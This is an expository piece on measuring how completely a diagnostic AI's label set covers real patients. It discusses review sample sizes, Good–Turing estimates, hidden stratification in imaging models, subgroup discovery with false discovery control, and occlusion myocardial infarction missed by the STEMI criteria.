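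"None of the above" on the short list covers the same possibilities as the three extra diagnoses plus "none of the above" on the long list. The doctors gave these possibilities 50% on the short list and a total of 69% on the long one. Gastroenteritis accounts for most of the difference, since they gave it 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

The list of possible diagnoses can change what doctors do. Researchers told 148 medical students about a woman with lupus who had a fever and a headache. One version named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, while the other also named four more serious conditions, including bleeding around the brain. Both versions said that many diagnoses were possible, but 20% of the students recommended a head CT scan after reading the shorter version and 32% after the longer one.

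One objection is that respondents may have reasonably assumed that a researcher who asks about a diagnosis has grounds to think it likely. Redelmeier and colleagues tested this with a different case, a man in hospital after a heart attack. On average, one group of students put his chance of surviving his stay at 78%, and another group put his chance of dying during it at 21%. These add up to 99%, so being asked about an outcome had not inflated its estimated probability. But when four groups of specialists each judged the probability of one of four possible survival periods, their averages added up to 164%. The researchers conclude that people overestimate whatever is spelled out, and they advise doctors to break broad categories into specific possibilities. This helps doctors consider diseases they have forgotten, but not diseases that nobody has thought of.

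None of these experiments compared reviewers who diagnosed real patients with and without a list, so the size of the effect on a coverage review is uncertain. But hiding the list takes very little effort, and the experiments are strong evidence against the easier method of showing doctors the list and asking what share of their patients it misses, because their answers would probably be too low.

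### How many cases to review

A review can find a missing disease only if at least one patient in the sample has it. If a disease affects a share p of patients, the chance that none of n patients has it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the clinic needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

This gives 299 cases for a disease that 1% of patients have and 2,995 for one that 0.1% have. Dividing 3 by the prevalence gives a quick approximation.

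By the same calculation, if reviewers check 299 patients and find no unlisted disease, the true share of unlisted cases could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. In a hospital with 100,000 patients a year, that would be 1,000 patients a year.

Finding one case is also a low standard, because a single odd patient seldom persuades anyone to change a list. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least five patients with a disease that affects 1% of its patients, the clinic needs a little over 900 cases. The main burden is expert time. If two experts each spend ten minutes on a record, reviewing 299 cases takes about 100 hours of their combined time, and reviewing 2,995 takes about 1,000.

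A clinic can estimate the total unlisted share from far fewer cases than it needs to find each missing disease. Suppose a list omits 100 diseases, each affecting 1 patient in 10,000. Together they affect 1% of patients, so a sample of 299 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one unlisted disease, but only a 3% chance of including any particular one. Reviewing the sample might therefore show that the list is incomplete without identifying most of the missing diseases. Rare diseases roughly fit this pattern, since there are thousands of them and each has few patients.

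### Estimating what the sample did not contain

Once the reviewers have finished, the developers can add every new diagnosis to the list, but some future patients will still have diseases that never came up in the review. The Good–Turing estimate of their share is the number of diagnoses that occur exactly once divided by the number of cases. If 12 diagnoses appear once each among 1,000 patients, the chance that the next patient has a diagnosis not yet seen is about 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

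To see why this works, suppose we pick one of the 1,000 patients at random and compare her diagnosis with those of the other 999. Twelve of the 1,000 have a diagnosis that no one else in the sample shares, so the chance that hers is new is 1.2%. The next patient to arrive is compared with 1,000 patients instead of 999, so her chance is nearly the same.

The algebra is short. If diagnosis i has probability pᵢ, the chance that it appears exactly once in n cases is n pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all diagnoses gives the expected number of singletons, as labels that occur once are called. Dividing by n then leaves

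Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

which is the probability that a new patient's diagnosis is absent from a sample of n − 1 others. The formula needs no guess about how many diseases exist or how common they are.

A diagnosis "not yet seen" is absent from the sample but may still be in the schema. Some of the 12 singletons will be rare diseases that the clinic already lists. Suppose three are, leaving nine unlisted. The review found directly that the clinic's current list misses about 4.0% of patients. If the developers add every unlisted diagnosis that the reviewers wrote down, the revised list should miss about 9/1,000, or 0.9%. The Good–Turing estimate is therefore most useful for deciding whether to stop reviewing or pay for another thousand cases.

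The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The cases are independent draws from a population that doesn't change. An outbreak breaks this assumption, as does counting one patient's repeat visits or several members of a family with the same inherited disease.
- The experts use names consistently. If four of the 12 singletons are only unusual names for diseases recorded elsewhere in the sample, the estimate should be 0.8%.
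- The labels are equally fine throughout. Reviewers who write "viral infection" for a dozen different illnesses will produce few singletons and a reassuringly low figure.
- The experts can identify the diseases. If they write "asthma" for every patient with an undetected tumour, the tumours add nothing to the count.

The figure is also imprecise when it is based on so few labels. With 12 singletons, the true chance could easily be half the estimate or nearly twice it. The figure also describes only the population that the sample came from, so it doesn't account for a disease that first appears next year.

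### Coverage in tests of diagnostic programs

An overall accuracy score usually doesn't separate cases where a program lacks the right diagnosis from cases where it has the diagnosis but fails to choose it. This distinction matters in *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems* (1994), an early comparison of the commercial programs DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases involving real patients, and the researchers entered them into each program, which returned a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The share of cases with a correct diagnosis ranged from 52% to 71% across the programs.

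If the evaluators accepted only the right disease, these scores put a limit on the missing categories. A program cannot name a disease that its knowledge base lacks, so one that was right in 71% of cases must have contained at least 71% of the diagnoses. At most 29% of the cases were unlisted for the best-scoring program, and at most 48% for the worst. The scores alone cannot narrow this further, because

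overall accuracy = share of cases listed × accuracy on listed cases

A program could score 52% by containing every diagnosis and picking the right one about half the time, or by containing 60% of the diagnoses and correctly identifying about 87% of those. Developers would need to improve the first program's reasoning and extend the second program's list. In *Relationships among performance scores of four diagnostic decision support systems*, Berner, Jackson and Algina (1996) returned to the same 105 cases and recorded whether each program's knowledge base contained the diagnosis. Any evaluation can do this with little effort, and should then report accuracy both for all cases and for the listed ones.

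The 1994 results are a poor guide to an ordinary clinic, because the clinicians chose the cases for their difficulty. But on average, each program suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts judged relevant but had not originally thought of. A coverage review could therefore add a second round. After the experts have written down their answers, they can look at the program's suggestions and revise, as long as the review keeps both versions.

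### When a name fails to match

Automating the mapping step can be misleading, as Singh (2026) shows in *NSIDDx*. NSIDDx is a prototype that combines a language model with large public databases of diseases and their symptoms. Singh drew test cases from a collection of 3,562 published reports of uncommon patients. The correct diagnosis exactly matched the name of a disease in the databases for only about 700 of these reports, or 20%.

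The databases may still contain diseases from the other 80% of cases, because doctors use different names for the same condition and a case report may describe a diagnosis at greater length than a database does. Singh's own test shows how much wording matters. He asked a small language model for five possible diagnoses in each of 500 randomly chosen cases. The model scored 6.6% when an answer had to match the correct diagnosis word for word, and 75.2% when it only had to be close in meaning, as judged by a program that turns phrases into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are.

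Singh then ran the same test on 250 of the cases whose diagnosis had an exact match in the databases. The scores were 14.0% and 73.6%. The model's wording therefore usually differed from the reference even when the disease was listed, so a coverage review that counted every mismatch as a missing category would greatly overstate how many cases fall outside the list.

Matching by meaning can err in the opposite direction, by treating two similar diseases as one. In 208 of the 500 random cases, the similarity program accepted the model's only match although the two names shared no significant words. Singh acknowledges that only expert review could show how many were true synonyms. His software also made errors when it translated symptoms into the databases' standard terms. It turned "no remarkable family history" into hereditary fructose intolerance, and in 26 cases it recorded as present a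 symptom that the patient did not have. Software can propose matches for a coverage review, but a person should confirm them, especially any that decide whether a case counts as unlisted.

The study also shows that a system can have a disease on its list and still rarely identify it. Part of NSIDDx ranks diseases by comparing the patient's symptoms with each disease's entry. Even in the 250 cases with a matching name, this part placed the right disease among its top five only 8% of the time. Singh attributes this to how few symptoms the databases record for many diseases. Before claiming that their system covers a disease, developers should therefore check that it can return that disease for a typical patient.

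### Counting diseases and counting patients

Coverage also differs greatly depending on whether one counts diseases or patients. The tenth edition of the ICD lacks specific codes for about 93% of the rare diseases that Orphanet listed in 2015, which still matters wherever hospitals train systems on records coded with that edition. But the share of patients without a specific code is much smaller. *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) cites an estimate that rare diseases affect between 263 and 446 million people, roughly 3% to 6% of the world's population, and some of those people have a disease with a specific code.

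Neither figure replaces a count at the clinic where the system will run. Almost all patients at a general practice might have a specific code, while most patients at a genetics clinic using the same list might not. This is another reason to draw consecutive cases from the clinic where the system will run.

Tests of rare-disease systems seldom count how many real cases fall outside the list. Singh and colleagues trained a small language model on 18,388 published cases covering 1,090 rare diseases and tested it on eight cases each of 250 diseases. All 250 diseases also appeared in the training data. As the researchers say, the test measures how well the model learned from different amounts of training on a disease, so it doesn't show how the model handles a disease missing from that data. Because the test used the same number of cases for each disease, it also doesn't show how common each disease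 is.

The wider literature has a related weakness. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning, Large Language Models, and Multimodal AI*, reviewed 81 studies of AI for diagnosing rare diseases in children. Of these, 76 reported internal validation, which tests a system on data from the same source as its training data, and only 21 included validation on outside data. If researchers choose which diseases to include in a dataset, their list will cover test cases from that dataset very well.

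### "Other" and "unspecified"

Most large code lists have residual codes for cases that fit nowhere else, and evaluators should count the two kinds separately. A code that begins with "other" usually means that the doctor knew what the patient had but the list had no specific code for it. An "unspecified" code, such as the ICD's "Pneumonia, unspecified organism", usually means that the record lacks detail. A high share of "other" codes suggests that categories are missing, while a high share of "unspecified" codes may only mean that doctors are ordering few tests or writing short notes.

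Residual codes record that none of the specific codes fitted, information that would be lost if coders had to choose a specific one. They also make the patients easier to find again. In early 2020, a researcher looking for American COVID-19 pneumonia cases could search for records with both "Other viral pneumonia" and "Other coronavirus". That search would also have returned pneumonias caused by older coronaviruses, which the researcher could not have told apart from COVID-19 by the codes alone.

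A residual code such as "other" can hide a cluster, because the total is the same whether twenty patients have the same new disease or twenty different ones. If the clinic also keeps the doctor's own words, someone can read the "other" cases each month and notice when several descriptions match. A catch-all with a probability attached has the same limitation, because a high probability of "something else" doesn't show whether today's unexplained patient resembles yesterday's.

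Once a system is in use, its operators can monitor the share of cases that receive a residual code such as "other". Suppose a hospital sees 2,000 patients a month and normally codes 4% of them, or 80, as "other". By chance, this number would vary with a standard deviation of about 9. If the hospital raises an alarm at three standard deviations above normal, the threshold is 106. A new disease that adds 20 patients a month brings the count to 100, which is below the threshold. A running total is more sensitive. Over two months the hospital would expect 160 patients and set its threshold at 197, and the new disease would bring the total to about 200.

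That calculation assumes that doctors code every new patient as "other". If they record half of them as ordinary pneumonia, a running total takes about seven months to reach the threshold. If they record all of them as pneumonia, it never reaches it. Similarly, the Ugandan patients whom doctors treated for tuberculosis before finding lung cancer would not have raised any count of unexplained illness. The share of patients coded as "other" can also change for reasons unrelated to disease. It may fall because an insurer starts rejecting vague codes, or rise because new software puts "other" at the top of a menu.

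If a classifier's list of labels has no residual category, its operators have no output to monitor for cases that fall outside the list. They can ask the doctors who use it to record when they reject all of its suggestions and what they think the patient has. Doctors who accept a wrong suggestion will leave no such record, so the hospital should also repeat the blind review from time to time, on a sample that includes patients with ordinary, confident diagnoses.

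## Finding unlabelled groups inside a category

A free-text review can miss groups within a category because a case counts as covered whenever the expert's written diagnosis is on the list. For example, a case labelled "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) counts as covered even though the category mixes treated and untreated patients. A model's overall score mostly reflects its results on the larger group, so it can hide poor results on the smaller one.

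In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) called this problem hidden stratification and tried three ways of finding it. A specialist can label the subclasses in advance, look for patterns in the model's errors, or have an algorithm group similar cases. None requires relabelling the training set, which is usually much larger than the test set.

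### Labelling subclasses in advance

In schema completion, someone who knows the disease draws up a finer list of subclasses, a specialist labels the test cases with it, and the evaluator scores each subclass separately. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. The model had an AUC of 0.994. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random image with the condition than to a random image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A radiologist sorted the fractures in the test set by where the bone had broken and how the break looked:

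| Fractures | Number | Sensitivity (share detected) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 643 | 0.981 |
| Pertrochanteric (just below the neck of the thigh bone) | 319 | 0.997 |
| Cervical (through the neck) | 81 | 0.911 |
| Subtle | 38 | 0.900 |

These figures imply that the model missed about 12 fractures, of which about seven were cervical. Cervical fractures were therefore 13% of the total but more than half of the misses. Doctors would probably most want help with the subtle fractures, since they can easily see obvious ones without software. There were only 38 subtle fractures, however, so the model's true sensitivity to them could be anywhere from about 76% to 96%.

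The second example was MURA, a collection of limb X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". A radiologist had relabelled some of the images by type of abnormality. The model's AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, a form of arthritis. The original labels were also poor, so merged categories are only part of the explanation. Only 60% of the arthritic joints had been labelled abnormal, compared with 92% of the fractures, so the model had learned from many arthritic joints labelled "normal". Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that this failure would harm many patients, since arthritis is rarely an urgent or surprising finding. They suspect that radiologists often leave such findings out of their reports, and that labels based on clinical practice therefore omit them too.

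Schema completion takes a lot of time because specialists have to label every test case. A professional body could at least publish a standard list of subclasses, so that all developers report the same ones. But the method finds only the subclasses someone thought to list, and a new disease or treatment can make the list out of date.

### Looking for patterns in the errors

In error auditing, an auditor looks for a recurring feature in the cases that the model missed or wrongly flagged, then labels that feature across the whole test set. The last step is necessary because a feature common among the errors may be just as common among the correct answers.

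Oakden-Rayner and colleagues audited a model trained on CXR14, a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist noticed that many of the pneumothoraces the model had missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to let trapped air out. Labelling the drains across the test set confirmed the pattern. The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. When the model reported a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time if there was a drain and 60% of the time if there wasn't.

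Detection matters most for patients without drains, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill. A drain means a doctor has already found and treated the pneumothorax, after which it is usually harmless. But 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had drains, so the score mostly measured how well the model detected cases that doctors had already found. A model that detected 95% of the cases with drains and only half of those without would still detect 86% overall.

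The model had probably learned to treat the chest drain as a sign of pneumothorax. In *LADDER*, Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024) trained a different classifier on the same collection and found an even larger gap. Their classifier recognised about 98% of pneumothoraces with chest drains and 31% of those without.

An audit needs fewer new labels than schema completion, but it depends on the auditor recognising a pattern. A rare subclass may produce only a handful of errors, as the subtle hip fractures did, and these are easy to overlook among hundreds of others. An audit also starts from disagreements between the model and the reference labels, so it misses any subclass that doctors and the model mislabel in the same way.

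### Clustering the network's features

The third method uses an algorithm to propose the groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a simple version:

1. Take all the test images in one category, such as pneumothorax, and extract the features that the network computes just before its label scores.
2. Divide the images into k clusters with an algorithm called k-means. It places k centres among the feature vectors, assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats until the assignments settle. Do this for k = 2, 3, 4 and 5.
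3. For each k, consider only clusters of more than 100 images and pick the two whose error rates differ most.
4. Of the pairs this produces, return the one whose centres are farthest apart.

A person then compares the images in the two clusters to work out what distinguishes them. The table shows how common the known subclasses were in each cluster:

| Subclass | High-error cluster | Low-error cluster | Whole category |
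|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax with a drain | 17% | 84% | 80% |
| MURA, metal hardware | 29% | 26% | 11% |
| MURA, degenerative disease | 12% | 8% | 43% |

On the chest X-rays, the algorithm separated images with drains from images without them, although it had no labels for drains. Anyone comparing the two clusters would soon notice the difference. On MURA, the two clusters contained similar shares of each subclass, so comparing them would have revealed neither subclass. Most of the arthritic joints were presumably in clusters that the algorithm did not return.

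The results differ because clustering, whatever the choice of k, can separate only images that the network's features already place apart. A drain is easy to see and helps to predict the label "pneumothorax", so training encouraged features that detect it. On MURA, training rewarded the network only for telling normal from abnormal, which it can do without distinguishing arthritis from a faint fracture. Arthritis is also subtle on an X-ray, and 40% of the arthritic joints were labelled "normal".

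Training can also remove information about the image itself. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, point out that networks learn to ignore variation that doesn't help with the label, even if that variation later causes errors. So they clustered X-rays by frequency spectrum, which describes how much of a picture is broad shading and how much is fine detail. The model's AUC varied more between these clusters than between random groups of the same size and class mix, in some cases nearly twice as much. But the images came from four collections, so the clusters may partly reflect which hospital's equipment took the picture. The method seems better suited to finding problems with scanners than to finding unlisted diseases.

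### Larger searches for failing groups

Many later methods take their features from a second network, trained separately from the one under test. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used CLIP, a general model of images and text with no special medical training. Their algorithm sorts images into 15 groups using CLIP's features and the tested model's predictions. To check it, they added artificial hospital tags and bright vertical lines to chest X-rays, making both marks more common in patients with the disease. Without labels for either mark, the algorithm found groups whose accuracies matched those of the four possible combinations of marks.

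The same team then looked for unknown groups in real X-rays. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested a model that detects enlarged hearts. They formed the groups using 22,263 images and measured the model's accuracy on another 22,281. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded information such as age, sex and the angle of the X-ray. In 11 of the 15 groups, accuracy differed significantly from accuracy on all other images, even after correction for the number of comparisons.

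These differences are real, but they don't show that the algorithm found 11 hidden subclasses. In the worst group, the model was 61% accurate because it had predicted an enlarged heart for almost everyone and 61% of the patients had one. Since the algorithm groups images partly by the model's predictions, it could produce such a group even if the patients had nothing else in common. The 2025 study found a similar group of 738 skin lesions, 17 of them malignant, on which a model was 5% accurate. The model must have called nearly all of the 721 benign lesions malignant. A hospital could usefully send all such cases to a specialist, even though the groups don't reveal a new kind of patient.

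Other groups were easier to interpret. Several consisted mainly of X-rays taken from one angle or showing medical devices, and one included many X-rays showing pacemakers. When the researchers retrained the model to do better on that group, its balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. This suggests that the group reflected a real weakness in the model, though only 200 test images had pacemaker labels. The researchers' descriptions of seven of the 15 groups include the word "unknown". Two groups with similar recorded characteristics differed by 24 percentage points in sensitivity, which would justify asking a radiologist to look at the images.

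The groups also depend on which features the algorithm uses. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced CLIP with a version trained on medical images, the gaps in accuracy stayed about the same but the groups changed. Four of the new groups were associated with lung diseases, while none of the old ones were. A developer therefore shouldn't treat either set as the true list of subclasses, and should probably try several sets of features.

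### Groups described in words

Once images have been clustered, someone still has to identify what the images in each cluster have in common. Ghosh and colleagues automate this step with a language model. Their method averages the features of the images that a classifier got right, subtracts the average for those it got wrong, and finds the sentences in radiology reports that best match the difference. From these sentences, the language model proposes attributes that the classifier may rely on, such as chest tubes. The method then estimates which images lack each attribute and checks whether the classifier makes more errors on them.

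This can find only attributes that radiologists write about. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) ties its explanations more closely to the model but has a similar restriction. It uses networks that first predict a list of named concepts and then base the final label on those concepts. Changing a predicted concept and recalculating the label shows which concepts contributed most to an error. However, if the true explanation is missing from both the concepts and the labels, the method will still attribute the errors to concepts on the list.

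Automatic descriptions can also be nonsense. *HiBug2* (2025) gives the example "a photo of skiing at sandal". Plausible but wrong descriptions are more dangerous, because people may act on them without checking.

Researchers can test how well these methods work by deliberately creating a failure and checking whether the methods find it. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, trained chest X-ray classifiers with three kinds of built-in weakness. They counted how many of the ten top-ranked images in a discovered group belonged to the intended group, meaning the one they had made the classifier fail on. For comparison, they calculated the share of all the classifier's errors that came from the intended group.

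| Weakness | Top ten images, using image features | All errors |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier associates medical devices with the absence of pneumothorax | 57% | 47% |
| Too few side-view X-rays of enlarged hearts in training | 62% | 30% |
| Wrong training labels for 30% of abnormal front-view X-rays | 67% | 67% |

Grouping the images helped a lot with the second weakness, a little with the first and not at all with the third. These results overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the algorithm formed up to five groups and Liu and colleagues reported the one that scored best. An auditor who didn't already know the answer could not have picked out that group. The words associated with the groups were more reliable. For the first weakness, terms such as "tube" and "line" came up consistently.

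People also find it hard to describe a group correctly. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed groups of everyday photographs to 15 people and asked them to describe where an object detector was failing. The researchers then found other photographs that fitted each description and measured the detector's accuracy on them. People were right more often when they saw groups produced by discovery algorithms than random errors. But descriptions that fitted more of the images in a group were no more likely to be correct, and different people often described the same group differently. If 18 of 20 misread photographs show snow, the detector may still work well on most snowy photographs, and the only way to find out is to test it on more of them.

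### How many of the groups are real

Searching through many groups produces false alarms even if nothing is wrong. Suppose an algorithm divides a test set into 100 clusters, and the model's true error rate is the same in all of them. If an evaluator tests each cluster at the usual 5% significance level, she should expect 100 × 0.05 = 5 false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

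Now suppose that ten of the clusters have a higher error rate, and that the test detects eight of them. The other 90 will produce about 4.5 false alarms, which is 36% of the 12.5 clusters she flags. This share, averaged over many repetitions, is the false discovery rate.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 0.05 to 0.0005, and keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the false discovery rate instead. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one no greater than its rank × 0.05/100, and flags that cluster and all those before it. Suppose the six smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0009, 0.0016, 0.004 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. With no correction, she would flag six clusters. With Bonferroni, she would flag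 two. With Benjamini–Hochberg, she would flag four, because the fourth p-value, 0.0016, is below 4 × 0.0005 = 0.002, but the fifth, 0.004, is above 5 × 0.0005 = 0.0025.

Correcting for multiple tests makes small subclasses much harder to detect. If a model is normally wrong on 10% of images, a cluster of 40 needs at least eight errors to be significant at the 5% level, and at least 12 after a Bonferroni correction for 100 tests. If the cluster is a hidden subclass with a 20% error rate, it would have at least eight errors 56% of the time, but at least 12 only 9% of the time. An evaluator worried about a rare and dangerous subclass may reasonably accept more false alarms at first and then collect more cases to check each one.

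Correcting for the number of tests is not enough if the evaluator uses the same images to choose a cluster and to test it. If 20 clusters of 100 images all have a true error rate of 10%, the worst of them will typically show an error rate of about 16% by chance. On new images, its error rate should fall back to about 10%. An algorithm that uses the errors to form its clusters can exaggerate the gap further by grouping mistakes together. To avoid this, Bissoto and colleagues formed their groups on one set of images and tested them on another.

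A shuffling test can give false reassurance for the same reason. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) clustered 1,253 difficult benchmark questions mainly by which of 18 language models had failed them. To check that the clusters were real, Saban kept them fixed and shuffled each model's passes and failures among the questions 1,000 times. The shuffled results never fitted the clusters as well as the original results. But that would probably happen even with meaningless clusters, because the algorithm had fitted them to the original results. A fair comparison would form new clusters after every shuffle, which Saban thought would take too much computation. Another check avoids this flaw by forming the clusters without one model and then predicting which clusters that model will fail. The best predictions had an AUC of 0.88.

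In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the most direct estimate of how often discovered patterns are false, though they studied a different kind of system. They had language models search for patterns in the output of text and image generators, such as dishes for which a generator writes longer recipes in French than in English. They then retested each reported pattern with 100 new queries. Across several existing search methods that did no statistical testing, they estimated that between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false.

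Madras and colleagues then had each method use half its queries to find patterns and the other half to test them, with a correction for the number of tests. This reduced the false discovery rate to around their 10% target, but the methods found 36% fewer true patterns on average. The rates could be quite different for groups of patients, because recipes have little in common with X-rays. But a hospital that finds a suspicious group should still test it on new patients before deciding whether it needs its own category.

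## Testing the categories against an outcome they did not define

A suspicious group of patients needs its own category only if telling them apart would help someone make a decision. An evaluator can investigate this by choosing an outcome that bears on the decision and that she can measure without using the schema:

1. Choose the outcome. It might be what a later scan shows, how the patient responds to treatment, or what the patient reports.
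2. Measure it in every patient or in a random sample, including patients whom the schema treats as unremarkable.
3. Train a model to predict the outcome from the system's inputs, or score an existing model against it.
4. On new patients, check whether the inputs predict the outcome among people who share a category.

Let S be a patient's category, X everything the system observes about her, and Y the outcome. If the category keeps everything in X that helps to predict Y, then

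P(Y | S, X) = P(Y | S)

Suppose 1,000 patients share a label and 250 of them turn out to have a blocked artery. If the equation holds, about 25% of any group picked from the 1,000 by looking at X should have a blocked artery. Now suppose a model uses X to pick 200 patients, and 150 of them have a blocked artery. That is 75%, compared with 12.5% of the other 800, so the label leaves out useful information. Scoring the model against the label would not have revealed this, because all 1,000 patients have the same label.

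A negative result is weaker evidence, because the inputs may contain no information about the outcome. For example, no analysis of readings from a conventional pulse oximeter would reveal carbon monoxide poisoning. A positive result shows that the categories are too coarse for predicting Y, but not that the patients fall into two distinct kinds. Replacing every blood pressure reading with "high" or "normal" also loses information, but it doesn't merge two diseases.

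### Heart attacks without the expected sign

In a heart attack, or myocardial infarction, part of the heart muscle dies because too little blood reaches it. The usual cause is a clot in a coronary artery, one of the vessels that supply the muscle. If the clot blocks the artery completely, the muscle beyond it can die within hours, so doctors try to reopen the artery immediately. They first find the blockage by coronary angiography, injecting dye through a thin tube and taking X-rays of where it flows. They can then perform percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), in which they widen the artery with a balloon and usually leave a metal stent to hold it open.

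Hospitals can't do an emergency angiogram on everyone with chest pain, so they choose patients largely by electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity from 12 angles, called leads. The ST segment is the normally level stretch of the trace between the spike of the main contraction and the wave of recovery. The current criteria define ST elevation as a new rise of at least 1 mm in this segment in two neighbouring leads, with higher thresholds for two of the chest leads.

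A patient who meets the criteria is treated as having an ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI) and goes for emergency angiography. A patient who doesn't meet them has a non-ST-elevation myocardial infarction (NSTEMI) if blood tests show a heart attack through changing levels of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Guidelines allow most NSTEMI patients to wait for an angiogram.

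The rule uses a sign on the ECG as a proxy for a blocked artery. Some cardiologists want to classify patients by the blockage itself. They use the term occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI) for a sudden blockage or near-blockage that will soon kill the heart muscle beyond it unless doctors reopen the artery or enough blood arrives by another route. They call other heart attacks non-occlusion myocardial infarctions.

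A woman may have a completely blocked artery even though her ST segment rises by only half a millimetre. Her doctor measures the trace correctly, sees the raised troponin and records NSTEMI. An angiogram the next day shows the blockage, but the diagnosis remains NSTEMI because the definition depends on the ECG. A hospital that audits how often its staff miss a STEMI will count her as a correct negative. *Bayesian Diagnosis of Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* traces the problem to the premise, built into the two categories, that a patient without ST elevation probably has no occlusion.

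Angiograms show that this premise is often false. *Angiographic prevalence of occlusion myocardial infarction* pooled data from more than 40,000 NSTEMI patients and found that about 25% had a completely blocked artery, or 34% counting near-total blockages. *Prevalence and Early Left Ventricular Outcomes of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction* found OMI in 112 of 340 patients without ST elevation (32.9%), some of whom had unstable angina rather than a heart attack. It cites other studies with figures of 24%, 32.5% and 34%, and one with 63%, which also counted arteries narrow enough to limit blood flow.

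Kirsten, Lopez-Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Occlusion myocardial infarction in type I NSTEMI*, studied 801 patients from emergency departments in five European countries. They found OMI in 31.3%, or 20.3% when they counted only cases with almost no blood getting through. Most estimates therefore lie between a fifth and a third. These estimates apply to patients who had an angiogram, and Kirsten and colleagues had to exclude 165 patients who never had one.

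### Training a model on the state of the artery

A model trained to reproduce the STEMI criteria could at best match them. Herman, Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *International evaluation of an artificial intelligence–powered electrocardiogram model*, instead trained a neural network to predict OMI, using 18,616 ECGs from 10,543 patients with a suspected heart attack or unstable angina. The network's only input is the ECG. Its training labels came from angiograms and from two specialists in recognising OMI on an ECG.

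To define OMI, the researchers used the TIMI scale, which grades blood flow through an artery from 0 (none) to 3 (normal). A patient had OMI if the symptoms and troponin indicated a heart attack and the angiogram showed either

- an artery responsible for the attack with a flow grade of 0 or 1, meaning that almost no blood was getting through, or
- a responsible artery with a grade of 2 or 3 that doctors had reopened urgently.

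They tested the model on 2,222 other patients in Europe and the United States. These patients had made 2,263 visits, 489 of them with OMI. The two specialists also read the test ECGs without seeing any clinical information.

| Method | Occlusions found, of 489 | Sensitivity | False alarms, of 1,774 | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEMI criteria | 159 | 32.5% | 41 | 97.7% |
| Two ECG specialists | 357 | 73.0% | 77 | 95.7% |
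| Model, usual threshold | 394 | 80.6% | 111 | 93.7% |
| Model, stricter threshold | 322 | 65.8% | 45 | 97.5% |

The first row shows how many occlusions the old categories missed. The ECG did not meet the STEMI criteria in 2,063 visits, and in 330 of these (16%) the patient had an occlusion. If an evaluator had used the STEMI criteria as the reference label, a doctor who applied them perfectly would have scored 100% while leaving two-thirds of the occlusions in the less urgent group.

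Any method can find more occlusions by allowing more false alarms, so the fairest comparison is between the first and last rows. At nearly the same specificity as the STEMI criteria, the model found about twice as many occlusions. A lower threshold for a positive result cannot explain this, so the model must have been using information in the ECG that the criteria leave out.

The schema puts all ECGs without ST elevation in one group, so the model's results for individual ECGs in that group provide the test described earlier. Among these ECGs, the model flagged 67.6% of those from patients with an occlusion and 5.8% of those from patients without one. At these rates, if 16% of a group have occlusions, a flagged patient would have about a 69% chance of having one, and an unflagged patient about a 6% chance.

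The two specialists found more than twice as many occlusions as the STEMI criteria did from the same ECGs, so hospitals already had much of the necessary information, but their rule discarded it. However, the specialists had also supplied some of the training labels and co-wrote the study, so the model's agreement with them is weak evidence that other doctors would see the same patterns.

The omission probably delayed treatment. Of the 330 patients with occlusions that the STEMI criteria missed, 112 had the artery reopened within two hours. The model identified 133 of the other 218 from their first ECG, and these patients had waited a median of 9.3 hours. A faster diagnosis would not have saved all of that time, since doctors also weigh symptoms, other illnesses and the risks of the procedure.

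### Which patients a study includes

An outcome measured independently of the schema is of little use if the schema determines who enters the study. Cooper, Genova and colleagues (2025), in *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, tested a version of the same model on 304 patients for whom a Houston hospital had activated its emergency STEMI pathway. The STEMI criteria identified 68.3% of the occlusions in this group, more than double the share they identified in the 2023 study.

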